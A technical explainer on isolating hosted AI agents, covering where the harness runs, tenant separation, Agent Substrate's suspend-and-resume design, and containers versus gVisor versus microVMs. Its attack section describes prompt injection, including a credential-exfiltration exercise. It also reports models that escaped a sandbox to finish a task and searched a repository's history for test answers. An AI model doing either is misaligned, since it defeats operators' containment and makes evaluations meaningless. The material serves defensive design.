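# Sandboxed platforms for AI agents: tenant isolation, scale-to-zero, and what each costs in security and money

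## Why hosted agents get their own sandboxes, and why most of these sit idle

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. The model proposes an action, a program carries it out, and the model uses the result to propose the next one. A coding agent's actions are mostly shell commands and file edits. A local agent runs these on the developer's laptop, while a hosted agent runs them on machines that belong to a platform with many other customers. Nobody at the platform can review the code beforehand, because the model writes it as it works. The operator therefore gives each running agent a sandbox, an isolated environment where bad code can damage only what is inside.

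Most of these sandboxes sit idle most of the time, while the agent waits for the model to respond, for a slow test run on another system to finish, or for a person to reply. An idle sandbox still occupies memory, which costs money, so platforms have begun to save idle sandboxes to storage, give the machine to another agent, and restore each saved sandbox when its next request arrives. Agent Substrate, an open-source system that began at Google, works this way.

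### One turn of a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a hosted agent to fix a failing test. The request goes to the harness, the program that drives the model. The harness assembles the model's context (standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools) and sends it to the model, which runs on separate servers, often at another company. The model can't execute anything itself, so it returns text that includes a structured request for a tool call, in this case to run the test suite. The harness passes the command to the sandbox, which runs it and returns forty lines of error messages. The harness appends them to the context and calls the model again. The model's next replies contain tool calls to read a file, then to change one line, then to run the tests again. Once a reply contains no tool call, the harness treats it as the answer.

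One running instance of an agent, with its own files and processes, is a session. Agent Substrate's word for it is "actor".

During all this the sandbox worked only while a command ran. NVIDIA's *Agent Substrate* (2026) says the waits between steps last from milliseconds to minutes, and gives a 10-millisecond shell command as an example of the work itself. According to the Kubernetes project's blog, an agent's workspace can be expected to sit idle for hours between tasks. Some sessions never need a sandbox, according to *The Agent Harness Belongs Outside the Sandbox*, Luzzardi's account from Mendral, a company whose agent serves teams of engineers. These descriptions come from people who build or buy remedies for idle sandboxes, and none is a measurement. But the pattern follows from the agent's loop, because the sandbox usually has nothing to run while the model generates text.

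Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across a cluster of machines, is poorly suited to agents that run short commands and then sit idle. It runs software in units called pods. To start a pod, it passes a request through an API server, admission checks, a database, a scheduler and a program on the chosen machine, then downloads the software and sets up the network. This takes seconds according to NVIDIA, or about one second according to the Kubernetes blog. Either delay is acceptable for a web server that will run for weeks, but too long for a 10-millisecond command. An operator can keep one pod running per agent and pay for the idle hours, or delete pods between turns and make the agent wait for a new one each time, without its earlier files and processes.

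Scale-to-zero avoids that choice. The platform releases all of an idle session's computing capacity and keeps only its storage. For agents, it must later restore the session with its files, and preferably its running processes, intact.

### Kernels, containers and virtual machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It manages the hardware and divides memory, processor time, files and network access among all other programs, so anyone who takes over the kernel controls the whole machine.

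To open a file or send data over the network, an ordinary program must make a system call, which is a request for the kernel to do the job. Linux has several hundred of these calls, and a hostile program can probe the kernel code behind each one with strange inputs.

A container is a group of processes that the kernel limits to a separate set of files, processes and network connections. It starts quickly and uses little extra memory. But all containers on a host (the physical or virtual machine that runs several sandboxes) make system calls to the same kernel, so one kernel flaw can expose them all.

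A virtual machine imitates a complete computer in software and runs its own kernel. Code that takes control of this kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines side by side. The extra kernel uses memory and takes time to start.

Agent platforms mostly use hardened or slimmed-down versions of these two, and Agent Substrate offers one of each: gVisor, which handles most of a container's system calls itself, and small virtual machines called microVMs. Operators pay for stronger isolation to protect against events like the one in October 2026, when researchers disclosed serious software flaws, some of them in the kernel. Chávez (2026) wrote in *Replit’s Architecture Behind Secure Agent Work* that the isolation already in place at Replit, a coding platform, had prevented exploitation of the kernel flaws, though this is the company's own account of its defences.

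### Harness inside the sandbox, or outside it

The harness can run in the same sandbox as the model's commands, or it can run on the operator's servers and call the sandbox over the network.

Running the harness inside the sandbox is simpler, because there is one container with one filesystem and a harness written for a laptop works unchanged. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* calls this arrangement convenient for prototypes. But the harness needs a key to call the model, and that key is in the same container as code that nobody has reviewed. *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026) reports another objection, from Nuno Campos of Witan Labs, that when the harness is inside, no part of the agent can have more privileges than its shell. If the agent has a web search tool, every script the model writes can reach the web too.

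Anthropic has moved the harness out of the sandbox in two products and published its reasons both times. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how its hosted service first ran everything in one container. If the container failed, the session was lost. If it hung, engineers couldn't tell from outside whether the cause was a harness bug or a lost network packet, and to investigate they had to open a shell in a container that often held a customer's data. The container also held credentials, which an attacker could expose just by using hostile text to get the model to read its own environment. In the redesign, the harness calls the sandbox like any other tool, passing a name and an input and getting back a string. If a sandbox fails, the tool call fails and the model can ask for another sandbox. A log of events is stored apart from both the harness and the sandbox, so a new harness can take over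 from a crashed one.

The move also made the service faster. The median wait for the model's first word fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%. Before, every session had to wait for a container to start up fully, even if it never used the container. The speedup came from removing this wait before the model's first word, so it should be smaller on platforms that start sandboxes in advance.

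The other product is Claude Cowork, a desktop agent whose commands run in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the harness first ran in the virtual machine too, and any failure at start-up made the product unusable. The engineers moved the harness out, left code execution inside, and judged the loss of security minimal. The best reason to question that judgment is in the same article, which notes that when everything ran inside, no outside program had the authority to grant an exception. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for developers' machines, has such a program. It decides whether the sandbox applies to each command, and persuasive injected text or one click by a tired user can get a command run without it. An outside harness keeps its secrets away from the model's code, but it also reads that code's output on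 every turn. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* advises developers to check sandbox output as they would user input.

Moving the agent's loop out of the sandbox takes engineering work. Chase notes that every command then has to cross a network. Luzzardi adds that ready-made harnesses stop working because they assume a local disk, and that a loop that may run for hours has to survive each software update on the servers. Mendral keeps its agent's notes in a database but presents them as files, so the model can read them the same way it reads source code. This fails when the agent searches the notes from the shell, because they don't exist in the sandbox. Luzzardi admits that the guards against this are imperfect.

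When the harness runs outside the sandbox, an operator can suspend the sandbox between commands without extra signalling, because the harness issues the commands. (Mendral's sandbox supplier resumes a sandbox in 25 milliseconds.) Luzzardi also argues that only an outside harness makes this possible, since nobody can suspend the thing the loop is running on. This seems too strong, because Agent Substrate accepts an entire agent, harness included, as one actor, freezes it from outside and wakes it when a request comes in. An inside harness does need extra signalling, such as the link NVIDIA describes between Agent Substrate and its own model-serving software. Through that link, Agent Substrate can suspend an actor during a long wait for the model and resume it as the answer nears completion.

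### Four separations a platform has to keep

A tenant is a customer, from a bank with ten thousand employees to one person on a free account, whose data and sessions the platform must keep from every other customer. Cloud companies have long run tenants who distrust each other on the same hardware, and kenhuangus argues in *The Untrusted Tenant* that most of their methods carry over to agents. The new difficulty is that an agent composes its actions as it runs. The platform has no clean build to inspect in advance, so its designers have to plan the boundary as if the agent were compromised from the first request.

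Sandbox from host comes first, since code that breaks out onto the host can usually reach every other sandbox there.

Tenant isolation depends on the sandbox boundary, but it can fail even when that boundary holds. Cloudflare's product uses a name to route each request to a sandbox, and the name doesn't prove who sent the request. A developer who takes the name from a URL without checking the caller can give one customer access to another's files without any exploit.

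Sessions within a tenant must be isolated from each other. Two employees of the bank may have no right to see each other's work, and an agent examining a suspicious download should not share a disk with one preparing a release. Cloudflare calls the sandbox the smallest unit of trust. Processes inside one can read the same files, and giving each user a separate Linux account doesn't help, because every process in a deployed Cloudflare sandbox runs with administrator privileges. Each user or job therefore needs its own sandbox. Some tenants deliberately share information between sessions, however. Mendral's customers want their agent to remember what it learned from one engineer when it works with another the next day. Anthropic warns that hostile instructions saved in such persistent memory load again each time the agent starts. If colleagues share the memory, the instructions would load for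 them too.

The remaining risk is to the things the agent's owner lends it, such as a token for the code repository or a customer database. Isolating the sandbox doesn't protect these, because the code that misuses the token is already inside. Cloudflare gives the example of a token in a repository's settings file, where any package that the tests load can read it. AWS's *Design principles* calls for credentials limited to a single session and states that the agent itself is not a trust boundary. Agent Substrate goes further and keeps credentials out of the sandbox; a gateway adds them to approved outgoing requests.

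### Who or what attacks

Some customers open accounts to attack the platform or its other tenants. They choose the code that runs in their own sandboxes, so a well-behaved model offers no protection against them, and they can try as often as they like. This was Anthropic's main worry when it prepared code execution for its chat service, and the work was traditional security work. The team focused its review on the parts it had built itself, reasoning that gVisor had already withstood well-resourced attackers for years.

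An honest customer's agent can also be hijacked by text it reads. Instructions hidden in a web page or a file can steer the model, an attack known as prompt injection, and the attacker then works from inside the victim's sandbox with the victim's permissions. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark such attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. In an internal exercise in February 2026, however, a researcher emailed an employee an ordinary-looking prompt to paste in, with a request to copy out cloud credentials among its setup steps, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the legitimate user, a filter had nothing unusual to detect, and only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

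Agents can also take harmful steps unprompted. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. It expects more capable models to make fewer mistakes but find more ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), on the design of its agent service, assumes that an agent will try to read and write what it shouldn't.

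Asking a human to approve each step works poorly as an alternative to sandboxing. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and they gave each prompt less attention as they saw more of them.

### Why scale-to-zero opens routes between tenants

Giving every agent its own machine and leaving it running removes most routes between tenants, but it costs too much. Scale-to-zero saves money by sharing machines and storing state, both of which create new routes between tenants.

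kagent's *Code Share*, a guide to running the agent framework kagent on Agent Substrate, describes the cycle. After a turn the platform saves the session as a snapshot, a stored copy of its files and memory, and the worker, a slot of computing capacity started in advance, takes the next session. The design aims at about 30 sessions per worker. Agent Substrate's public demonstration has the same ratio, with about 250 actors on 8 workers and only 6 of them running at the moment shown. (It is a demonstration, and says little about how idle paying customers' agents are.)

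When tenants share a host, a kernel flaw or hardware leak can expose one tenant to another. Tenants may also use the same worker one after another, and unless the platform clears it between sessions, a new session can find what the last one left behind. Agent Substrate says it scrubs the worker's local state between runs.

Storing memory creates a different risk, because data that used to vanish when a program ended now sits in a file, along with any passwords it contained. Someone can copy or tamper with that file, or the platform can restore it for the wrong person. Cloudflare warns of the simplest case, where a platform reuses a snapshot for another user and gives them the earlier user's files.

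An operator can recover some of this, for instance by reserving each worker for a single tenant. But this leaves more workers idle and adds back the expense that scale-to-zero is meant to remove.

### From serverless functions to Agent Substrate

From the mid-2010s, cloud companies offered serverless functions, which ran short pieces of customers' code on demand and were charged only for the time they ran. These suited programs that keep nothing between calls, including early uses of generative AI, but not agents, whose files and processes have to last. Kubernetes developers responded with Agent Sandbox, an extension for single, long-lived, mostly idle workloads, and Google previewed a hosted version in November 2025. On 20 May 2026 Royal and Hockin (2026), in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*, announced its general release and introduced Agent Substrate, which they said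 was needed because suspending and resuming millions of agents was pushing the limits of Kubernetes' own control machinery. Agent Sandbox supplies the isolated environment, while Agent Substrate places agents on workers and moves them between workers (InfoQ, 2026). Agent Substrate's maintainers did not share a first threat model until 18 June, and Taufen (2026), in *Substrate Threat Model*, wrote that "we probably missed some important things". On 5 November Bradstock (2026), in *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF*, announced version 1.0 and the donation of both Agent Substrate and gVisor to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which also looks after Kubernetes. The foundation had accepted both projects in October into its "Sandbox" tier, which CNCF's *Agent Substrate* (2026) describes as being for experimental projects not yet widely tested in production; the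 tier's name is unrelated to isolation.

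## How a request wakes a sleeping session

Agent Substrate uses Kubernetes to run the machines and adds its own control plane, with services that record every session, choose where each one runs, and trigger suspends and resumes. When a request arrives for a sleeping session, only Agent Substrate's services handle it. Kubernetes starts the workers beforehand.

### Actors, templates, atespaces and worker pools

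Two weeks after Agent Substrate 1.0 came out, *Agents that sleep on your own Kubernetes cluster with Agent Substrate* (Baeke, 2026) described running a small agent on it. The agent is a container that answers HTTP requests and passes each message to Claude. Its ActorTemplate specifies the software image, one processor core, 512 MiB of memory, the kind of worker to use, and how much of the agent's state a snapshot should hold. When an operator creates a template, Agent Substrate starts the container once and saves a golden snapshot, from which every new actor starts.

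An actor is one instance of the template, in this case one conversation. Creating an actor does not start a process. In *Scaling Actors and Workers With HPA In Agent Substrate*, Levan (2026) created six actors for a test in October, and all six began suspended, as records plus one golden snapshot. An operator can therefore register many sessions before any of them uses memory on a worker.

Templates and actors belong to an atespace, a named boundary that works like a folder. The full name of Baeke's conversation is `lg-demo/conv-1`, so another customer could have a `conv-1` in a different atespace without a clash.

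A WorkerPool is a set of Pods that Kubernetes starts in advance. Each Pod runs Agent Substrate's worker software, which loads actors into sandboxes inside the Pod. InfoQ compares a worker to a Kubernetes node (a machine in the cluster) and an ActorTemplate to the specification of a Pod. The template selects its pool by a label. The label Baeke used doesn't refer to the atespace, so two customers whose templates select the same pool would share its workers. An atespace keeps names and records apart, but an operator who also wants separate hardware has to set up separate pools.

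In version 1.0, only the WorkerPool is a Kubernetes object. Atespaces, templates and actors are records in a PostgreSQL database, so the `kubectl get` command doesn't list them. Older guides differ because earlier versions kept templates in Kubernetes and actor records in Redis, an in-memory store. Kubernetes' access rules cover only Kubernetes objects, so Agent Substrate needs its own rules to control who may see or wake a session.

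### From the router to a running process

Suppose `conv-1` is asleep and its user sends a message. The client sends an ordinary HTTP request to Agent Substrate's router, with a header that names the actor.

The router calls the control plane's main service, `ate-api-server`, to resume that actor. According to *Learn Agent Substrate*, a visual guide to the code as it stood in June 2026, the router made this call for every request, whether or not the actor was asleep. The control plane reads the actor's record, which, according to DZone, tracks its identity, lifecycle state, placement and snapshots. If the actor is already running, the control plane returns its placement. If it is suspended, the control plane looks for a worker in the right pool with enough free processor time and memory.

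Each machine runs a node agent called `atelet`, which fetches the actor's snapshot from object storage, a service that holds large files and serves them over the network. A helper program inside the worker Pod then restores the snapshot, either with gVisor's restore command or as a microVM. If the snapshot includes memory, the AI agent's processes resume where they stopped. Baeke's agent depends on this because it keeps the conversation only in the memory of a Python process and would otherwise lose it.

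Finally, the router rewrites the request's address and forwards it to the worker. The client doesn't have to treat a sleeping session differently, since the only effect is a slower reply. The agent's own calls to Claude go through the gateway that adds credentials.

Agent Substrate can't reliably detect whether a quiet process has finished or is waiting for a download, so the decision to put a session back to sleep has to come from outside the platform. *Where Kubernetes falls short for AI agents* (Ibryam, 2026) leaves that decision to the application, which orders the suspend once it determines that this is safe. In an early demonstration in the project's first README, an agent suspended itself. After the suspend order, the helper freezes the sandbox, `atelet` uploads the snapshot, and the control plane records the actor as suspended and frees its place on the worker. The upload has to finish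 before Agent Substrate scrubs the worker for its next actor, because the worker holds the only current copy of the session until the upload is complete.

### Why a new Pod takes seconds

Ordinarily, a program starts a Pod by sending a description of it to the Kubernetes API server. Admission checks approve or amend the description, and the API server writes it to etcd, a database that copies each write to several machines before confirming it. The scheduler finds the unassigned Pod, compares the machines that could run it, and records its choice through the API server. The kubelet, Kubernetes' agent on the chosen machine, picks up the assignment, downloads the software image if the machine lacks it, and has a network address set up. The program inside the Pod starts only after these steps, and it may still have to load libraries.

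These components communicate by writing records and watching for changes, so any of them can crash and catch up later from the records. But every hand-over adds delay, and downloading an image of several hundred megabytes can itself take seconds. Agent Substrate avoids nearly all of this delay because the worker Pod already has its machine, address and image. A full snapshot also has the libraries in memory, because the golden snapshot comes from a container that has already started.

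The number of requests is a problem as well as the delay. Google Cloud argues that millions of sub-second tool calls would overwhelm a standard Kubernetes control plane. Posta (2026), in *Announcing kagent 1.0 GA*, adds that a Pod created for a single tool call can spend more time in the API server and scheduler than running. Google and Posta's company, Solo.io, maintain Agent Substrate together, so neither is neutral. Still, the arithmetic supports their argument, since a Pod that takes one second to start and then runs a 10-millisecond command spends 99% of its time starting.

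### Agent Sandbox keeps one Pod per sandbox

Kubernetes Agent Sandbox, the older of the two projects, uses the slow path but completes most of it before the request arrives. Each sandbox is a single Pod, which Kubernetes manages as one long-lived unit. The operator keeps a warm pool of sandboxes that have already started. When an application needs one, it files a claim and receives a waiting sandbox, and Kubernetes then refills the pool. Google Cloud's hosted version also keeps a cheaper reserve of suspended virtual machines that can replenish the warm pool quickly.

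Google Cloud says this service can provide up to 300 sandboxes a second in each cluster. A third-party guide, *Kubernetes Agent Sandbox*, adds that 90% of allocations finish within 200 milliseconds. Sandboxes from the warm pool are fresh, so a coding agent still has to clone the repository and install packages before it can continue yesterday's work. The half-second promised for Agent Substrate is longer but not directly comparable, because it is the time to restore a session with the repository and packages already in place.

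A claimed sandbox also holds its Pod's memory while the agent waits. Posta imagines ten thousand sessions, of which only a few hundred are working at any moment. If each session has its own Pod, the operator pays for all ten thousand.

For a company with forty agents I would expect that expense to matter less than the simplicity.

Everything Agent Sandbox creates is an ordinary Kubernetes object, so the usual tools and access rules apply, and no session moves into a worker that another tenant has just left. Microsoft's managed service, Azure Container Apps Sandboxes, is closer to Agent Substrate's design. Baeke had used it earlier for a set of personal assistants. The service suspends each microVM when its agent goes idle and resumes it, with its disk, at the next message.

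### The project's figures, and how many actors fit on a worker

Besides the demonstration's 250 or so actors on 8 workers, Agent Substrate's home page reports that a suspended actor resumes in under 500 milliseconds and that the system handles more than 500 suspends and resumes a second. These are the project's own numbers, and the page doesn't give the snapshot size or hardware behind them. kagent's *Secure platform for managing AI agents on Kubernetes* reports a wake-up time of "as little as 150ms", which is a best case.

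The figures can't all describe the same cluster. If each operation takes half a second, 500 a second means about 250 are running at any moment, but eight workers with one active actor each can run only eight. The ratio of 250 registered actors to 8 workers is also a poor measure of performance, because the pool is limited by how many actors need to run at once, and a suspended actor takes up only storage. An operator could register 2,500 actors on the same eight workers and advertise a ratio ten times better.

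Sources disagree on how many active actors one worker can hold, mostly because the software changed. The June guide shows one actor per Pod, and CNCF's *Is a Pod the Right Deployment Unit for an AI Agent?* (2026), from July, lists one actor per worker. The home page still shows one per worker in its demonstration. But in Levan's October test, the worker list shows 1 actor on each worker out of a possible 1,000. A second actor didn't fit only because each actor requested 768 MiB of memory and each worker had 1 GiB. Baeke, writing about version 1.0, confirms that workers take on actors until they run out of CPU and memory.

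A worker in version 1.0 can run several active actors, each in its own sandbox. Counting only memory, an 8 GiB worker would have room for ten of Levan's actors. This saves money, but it also lets two tenants be active in the same Pod at the same time, whereas before they could only use it one after another.

Posta reports that Solo.io has customers running the system in production at scale. Baeke, who has no product to sell here, thinks it is a bit early for most of the customers he works with.

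### When every worker is full

In the demonstration, the two workers that aren't running an actor are loading or saving one, so a request for any other actor has to wait.

The router handles this by request parking, which means it holds the request open until a worker has room instead of returning error 503, "service unavailable". NVIDIA lists parking among the features contributed to the project, and the project's August README describes it as a way to handle brief shortages.

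If the shortage lasts, a waiting request can time out. Levan tested this with two workers that each had room for one actor. Requests to the first two actors filled the pool, and a request to a third waited and then failed with a 504 (timeout) error. After Levan suspended the first actor by hand and sent the request again, the third actor started. The failed request hadn't harmed the sleeping session, because nothing had touched its snapshot. In general, though, a client that receives a 504 can't be sure whether the agent got the message, so an automatic retry may make the agent do the same job twice.

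The lasting remedy is to add workers, which Kubernetes can do automatically by enlarging a WorkerPool as demand grows. Both Levan's guide and the README include a working example. But each new worker is a new Pod, and starting a Pod is the slow step that Agent Substrate was built to avoid. If the cluster has no spare machine, it must obtain one first. Parking a request helps only if the router's time limit is longer than the total delay. An operator who can't accept the risk of a timeout has to keep spare workers running, and the number needed depends on how likely it is that many sessions will wake at once.

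Sharing a pool also lets one tenant's burst of activity delay the others. If one tenant wakes two hundred agents at once, another tenant's single request can end up waiting behind them. Separate pools prevent this, but each needs its own spare workers.

### When a worker dies

If a worker crashes, or Kubernetes evicts its Pod because the machine is short of memory, Kubernetes starts an empty replacement. In the setup Baeke describes, Agent Substrate writes an actor's snapshot when it suspends the actor, so the control plane can restore only the state from the last suspend, and any later work is lost. An actor that has never been suspended goes back to the golden snapshot, without any of its user's work.

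Posta argues against giving each agent a Pod partly because restarts and evictions can destroy the agent's workspace. Agent Substrate limits the loss to the work a session has done since it last paused, so a session that works for three hours without a pause can still lose all three hours of work. Planned maintenance is easier because the operator can suspend the actors on a machine before shutting it down.

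Restoring a session from a snapshot doesn't undo what the agent did outside the sandbox. Suppose an agent pushes a change to a repository and its worker dies before the next snapshot. The restored agent has no record of the push and may try it again. If the harness runs outside the sandbox and keeps its own log, as in Anthropic's redesign, the log still shows that the command ran, and the harness can pass this to the model. A harness inside the sandbox loses that record along with the files. An application can limit the damage by suspending the session after each step that would be hard to repeat, but each suspension requires a snapshot and a short wait.

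### Two requests for one sleeping actor

A user may message a session at the same moment that a scheduled job calls it. If the control plane handled the two requests separately, it could restore the same snapshot on two workers. The copies would start with the same name and files, then diverge once either ran a command. When the platform later suspended them, one copy's work could overwrite the other's.

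The control plane must therefore allow only one resume. The June version kept locks in Redis beside the actor and worker records, so that one request could claim the actor while the other waited. Version 1.0 keeps the records in PostgreSQL, which can do this with a conditional update that marks the actor as resuming only if it is still suspended. The second request can then go to the worker where the actor is already resuming.

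Even with locks, two copies of an actor can run at once if a worker loses its network connection but keeps running. The control plane gets no answer, assumes the worker has died and restores the actor elsewhere, while the old copy keeps executing commands. A common defence in distributed systems is to number each restore and have the storage service reject writes with an old number. The control plane can also wait for proof that the old Pod has stopped, but the session is unavailable until then.

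Even when all this works, both messages reach the same process at nearly the same time. Ibryam points out that Agent Substrate has no information about prompts, models or tools. It can't put the turns of a conversation in order, so the agent's developer must handle the ordering.

### When the control plane fails

Because Kubernetes is off the request path, a short outage of its API server needn't stop existing workers from waking sessions. Waking depends instead on Agent Substrate's own services, so if `ate-api-server` or its database stops, no sleeping session can wake. If the router still calls the control plane for every request, as it did in June, users can't reach running sessions either. An object storage outage is less severe because running actors can continue, but the platform can't save them or restore others.

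Restoring the database with old data is more dangerous than leaving it down. After a restore from yesterday's backup, records would point to yesterday's snapshots, and a record might list an actor on a worker that now holds someone else's actor.

### Reaching the wrong session

Workers often switch actors, so an address that was right a minute ago may now belong to another tenant. If the router used a cached address for `conv-1` after `conv-1` had gone to sleep and another customer's actor had taken its place, it would deliver the message, perhaps with a confidential document attached, to that customer's agent. Looking up the address for every request prevents most such errors but adds one call each time. The actor can still move between lookup and delivery, so the worker should also refuse a request for an actor it doesn't hold. Agent Substrate gives every actor its own short-lived certificate,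 which offers a way to check that the right one is answering.

Mistakes can also happen before the request reaches the router. Levan's test commands include the actor's name but no credential, which is reasonable in a lab where they pass through a private tunnel into the cluster. In real use, callers must authenticate at the router, according to the home page. But the caller is often a company's web application acting for all its customers, and its credential is valid whichever customer it is serving. According to Ibryam, that application has to authenticate each user and match the user to a session. Agent Substrate's built-in support for acting on a user's behalf is still being designed.

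If the application's table wrongly pairs Alice with Bob's conversation, the router still delivers her message, because the credential is valid and the actor exists. Bob's agent then wakes up and answers Alice using Bob's files. A stronger sandbox would not prevent this, just as it would not in Cloudflare's example of a sandbox name taken from a URL. It would help if the application used a separate credential for each customer and the router accepted it only for that customer's atespace. A wrong entry could then still connect a user to a colleague's conversation, but not to one belonging to another company.

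## Four ways to wall off a sandbox

Once a request reaches the right session and the agent's code starts to run, only the sandbox separates that code from the other tenants on the machine. Platforms build sandboxes in four main ways: ordinary containers, gVisor, microVMs, and language runtimes that give code no system calls. These differ in how they handle even simple operations. Suppose the coding agent runs its tests, and Python has to open `/workspace/settings.py`.

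### In an ordinary container

Python calls `openat`, the system call that opens a file. The processor switches from user mode, in which programs run, to kernel mode and starts running the host kernel's code. A filter called seccomp checks whether the container may make this call. Container software usually blocks a few dozen rare or dangerous calls, but almost no program can work without `openat`, so the filter allows it.

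The kernel then looks up the path one folder at a time. Each container has its own list of mounted filesystems, so `/workspace` leads to this container's folder, and no path leads to another container's. The kernel checks the permissions, has the filesystem driver find the file, and returns a number that Python uses for later reads. If the folder entries are already in memory, this takes about a microsecond.

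All of this is shared kernel code, so an attacker who finds an exploitable bug in the path lookup, the filesystem driver or any other permitted call can take over the machine. *GKE Sandbox*, Google Cloud's guide to sandboxing on its hosted Kubernetes service (GKE), identifies a second target, the container runtime. This program sets up containers and often runs with high privileges on the host.

In return, an ordinary container runs almost any Linux software at full speed on any Linux machine. Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* describes a 2017 test by the company's research team in which a Docker container took about 150 milliseconds to start. Most of that time went to setting up files and networking rather than to isolation.

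### In gVisor

gVisor answers most system calls in a user-space kernel called the Sentry, an ordinary program in the language Go. When Python executes `openat`, the host kernel doesn't carry out the call. In gVisor's default mode it interrupts the thread with a signal, and control passes to the Sentry.

The Sentry looks up the path in its own tables and checks permissions with its own code. It can open files that exist only inside the sandbox, such as temporary files, without using the host's filesystem. But if `settings.py` is in a folder on the host, the Sentry has to fetch it. In the original design, the Sentry couldn't open host files itself, so it sent a message to a helper process, the Gofer, which opened the file and passed it back. Since 2023, the Sentry has by default held handles to the container's folders and opened files beneath them directly, under a filter that stops it from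 following links out of those folders. Either way, Python gets back a number that has meaning only in the Sentry's tables.

To escape, an attacker first needs a bug that lets them run their own code in the Sentry. This gives them control of one unprivileged process, which a filter limits to a fraction of the host's system calls. They then need a second bug, in host kernel code that those calls can reach.

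Operators can check from the outside which kernel a Pod is using. In the example in Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox*, a Pod in gVisor reports kernel version `4.19.0-gvisor`, while its host runs 6.12.94. In an ordinary container, the two versions would match. Google advises operators to trust the Pod's recorded configuration over the output of any program inside it, because hostile code can fake that output.

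Going through the Sentry slows system calls, and opening files is close to the worst case. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu, Caraza-Harter and colleagues, 2019) found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container. Opening and closing a file outside the Sentry took 216 times as long. These figures overstate today's delays because they predate the direct file access that gVisor introduced in 2023. File access still seems relatively slow, though, since Google still recommends microVMs over gVisor for programs that perform many small reads and writes.

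Coding agents often run such programs. Installing JavaScript packages or checking a large repository for changes can access tens of thousands of small files. If opening each file took 50 microseconds longer than in a container, a build that opened 100,000 files would take five seconds longer. A program that mostly calculates would barely slow down, because it runs directly on the processor and rarely calls the Sentry.

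Google says gVisor sandboxes start in less than 200 milliseconds. They use little memory at first, and the overhead grows with what the program does.

Software compatibility was long the standard complaint against gVisor, because a program fails if it needs a system call the Sentry lacks. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agent harnesses (OpenClaw, PicoClaw and Hermes Agent), the Chrome browser, a chat server and a model server, each in gVisor. They also ran Docker inside gVisor and used it to build a browser package they didn't trust. Docker needed extra network permissions within the sandbox, and one set of containers needed fixed addresses because Docker's usual name lookup didn't work. The demonstration comes from the gVisor project and includes no speed measurements, but it is good evidence that ordinary agent software runs in gVisor. Google's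 hosted version of gVisor is more restrictive and doesn't support privileged containers.

### In a microVM

A microVM has its own kernel, called the guest kernel. Firecracker, a program AWS developed for its serverless functions, runs microVMs on the host. It relies on KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that operates the processor's virtualization features.

Python executes `openat` again, but this time the processor switches to the guest kernel, which looks up the path on its own filesystem without involving the host. If the data it needs is already in the guest's memory, opening the file takes about as long as in a container.

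Otherwise the guest kernel has to read its virtual disk. It writes a request into memory it shares with Firecracker, giving the position on the disk and where to put the data, then signals the device. The signal makes the processor leave the virtual machine and enter KVM, which wakes Firecracker. Firecracker checks the request, reads the matching part of the large file that serves as the disk, copies the data into the guest's memory and sends an interrupt. Because the host receives positions in that file instead of the path `/workspace/settings.py`, the host's path lookup code isn't exposed to the tenant.

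An attacker who takes over the guest kernel is still confined to the microVM. To escape, they would need a bug in KVM, which would give them the host kernel directly, or a bug in Firecracker's device code, which would give them one host process. A companion program called the jailer confines that process to an almost empty folder and a short list of system calls, so the attacker would still need a bug in the host kernel.

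Firecracker keeps its device code small. Its home page lists only five emulated devices, whereas a conventional virtual machine may offer dozens. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker, Iordache and colleagues, 2020) puts the program at about 50,000 lines of Rust, compared with more than 1.4 million lines for QEMU, the usual program for running virtual machines on Linux.

According to the 2020 paper, Firecracker also boots a microVM in under 125 milliseconds, adds less than 5 MB of memory overhead per microVM, and can create up to 150 microVMs a second on one host. Firecracker's home page lists the same three figures today. They are better read as limits the project commits to meeting than as new measurements. The memory figure excludes memory used by the guest kernel.

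Disk access was the weak point in 2020. Firecracker managed about 13,000 small reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, because it handled requests one at a time. Its developers have since added a way to handle several at once. The limit wouldn't affect an agent that works on files already in guest memory, but it might slow one that reads a large repository for the first time.

Kata Containers runs a whole Kubernetes Pod inside a virtual machine so that operators can keep their usual container tools. Agent Sandbox's *Kata Containers Isolation* explains that an operator selects it by changing one field in the Pod's specification, the same field that selects gVisor. On GKE, Kata works with Cloud Hypervisor, another small Rust program for running virtual machines.

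In Kata's usual setup, the guest gets its container's folders from the host instead of from a virtual disk. When a program in the guest opens a file, the guest kernel sends a message to a file-sharing process on the host, which opens the real file. So the host again looks up a path that the tenant chose, and the file-sharing process gives an attacker another target.

Kata is also heavier. Google gives a start time of one to two seconds and a fixed overhead of 130 MiB of memory and a quarter of a processor core for each Pod. A hundred small sandboxes would use 25 cores and nearly 13 GiB before running any of the agents' code. The 2020 paper measured only about 13 MB for Cloud Hypervisor alone, so most of Google's 130 MiB probably goes to the guest kernel and Kata's helper programs. On Azure, a Pod that declares no limits gets a virtual machine with 2 GB of memory and one core by default, according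 to Microsoft's *Pod Sandboxing (preview) with Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)*. Those figures are the size of the virtual machine, which an operator can change, not its overhead.

Firecracker's 125 milliseconds and Google's one to two seconds are compatible because they cover different things. Firecracker's figure is for booting a minimal machine, while Google's also includes starting a Pod's containers after the kernel and comes from machines that are themselves virtual. A comparison of gVisor with "microVMs" can therefore make either one look faster, depending on which figure it uses.

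### Finding a machine that can run microVMs

Firecracker and Kata normally need a host that can use the processor's virtualization features. Physical servers can, but most cloud machines are already virtual machines, and the cloud provider's hypervisor is using those features. Running another virtual machine inside one requires nested virtualization, in which the provider's hypervisor emulates the features. That hypervisor must intervene every time the inner machine needs the host, which slows input and output.

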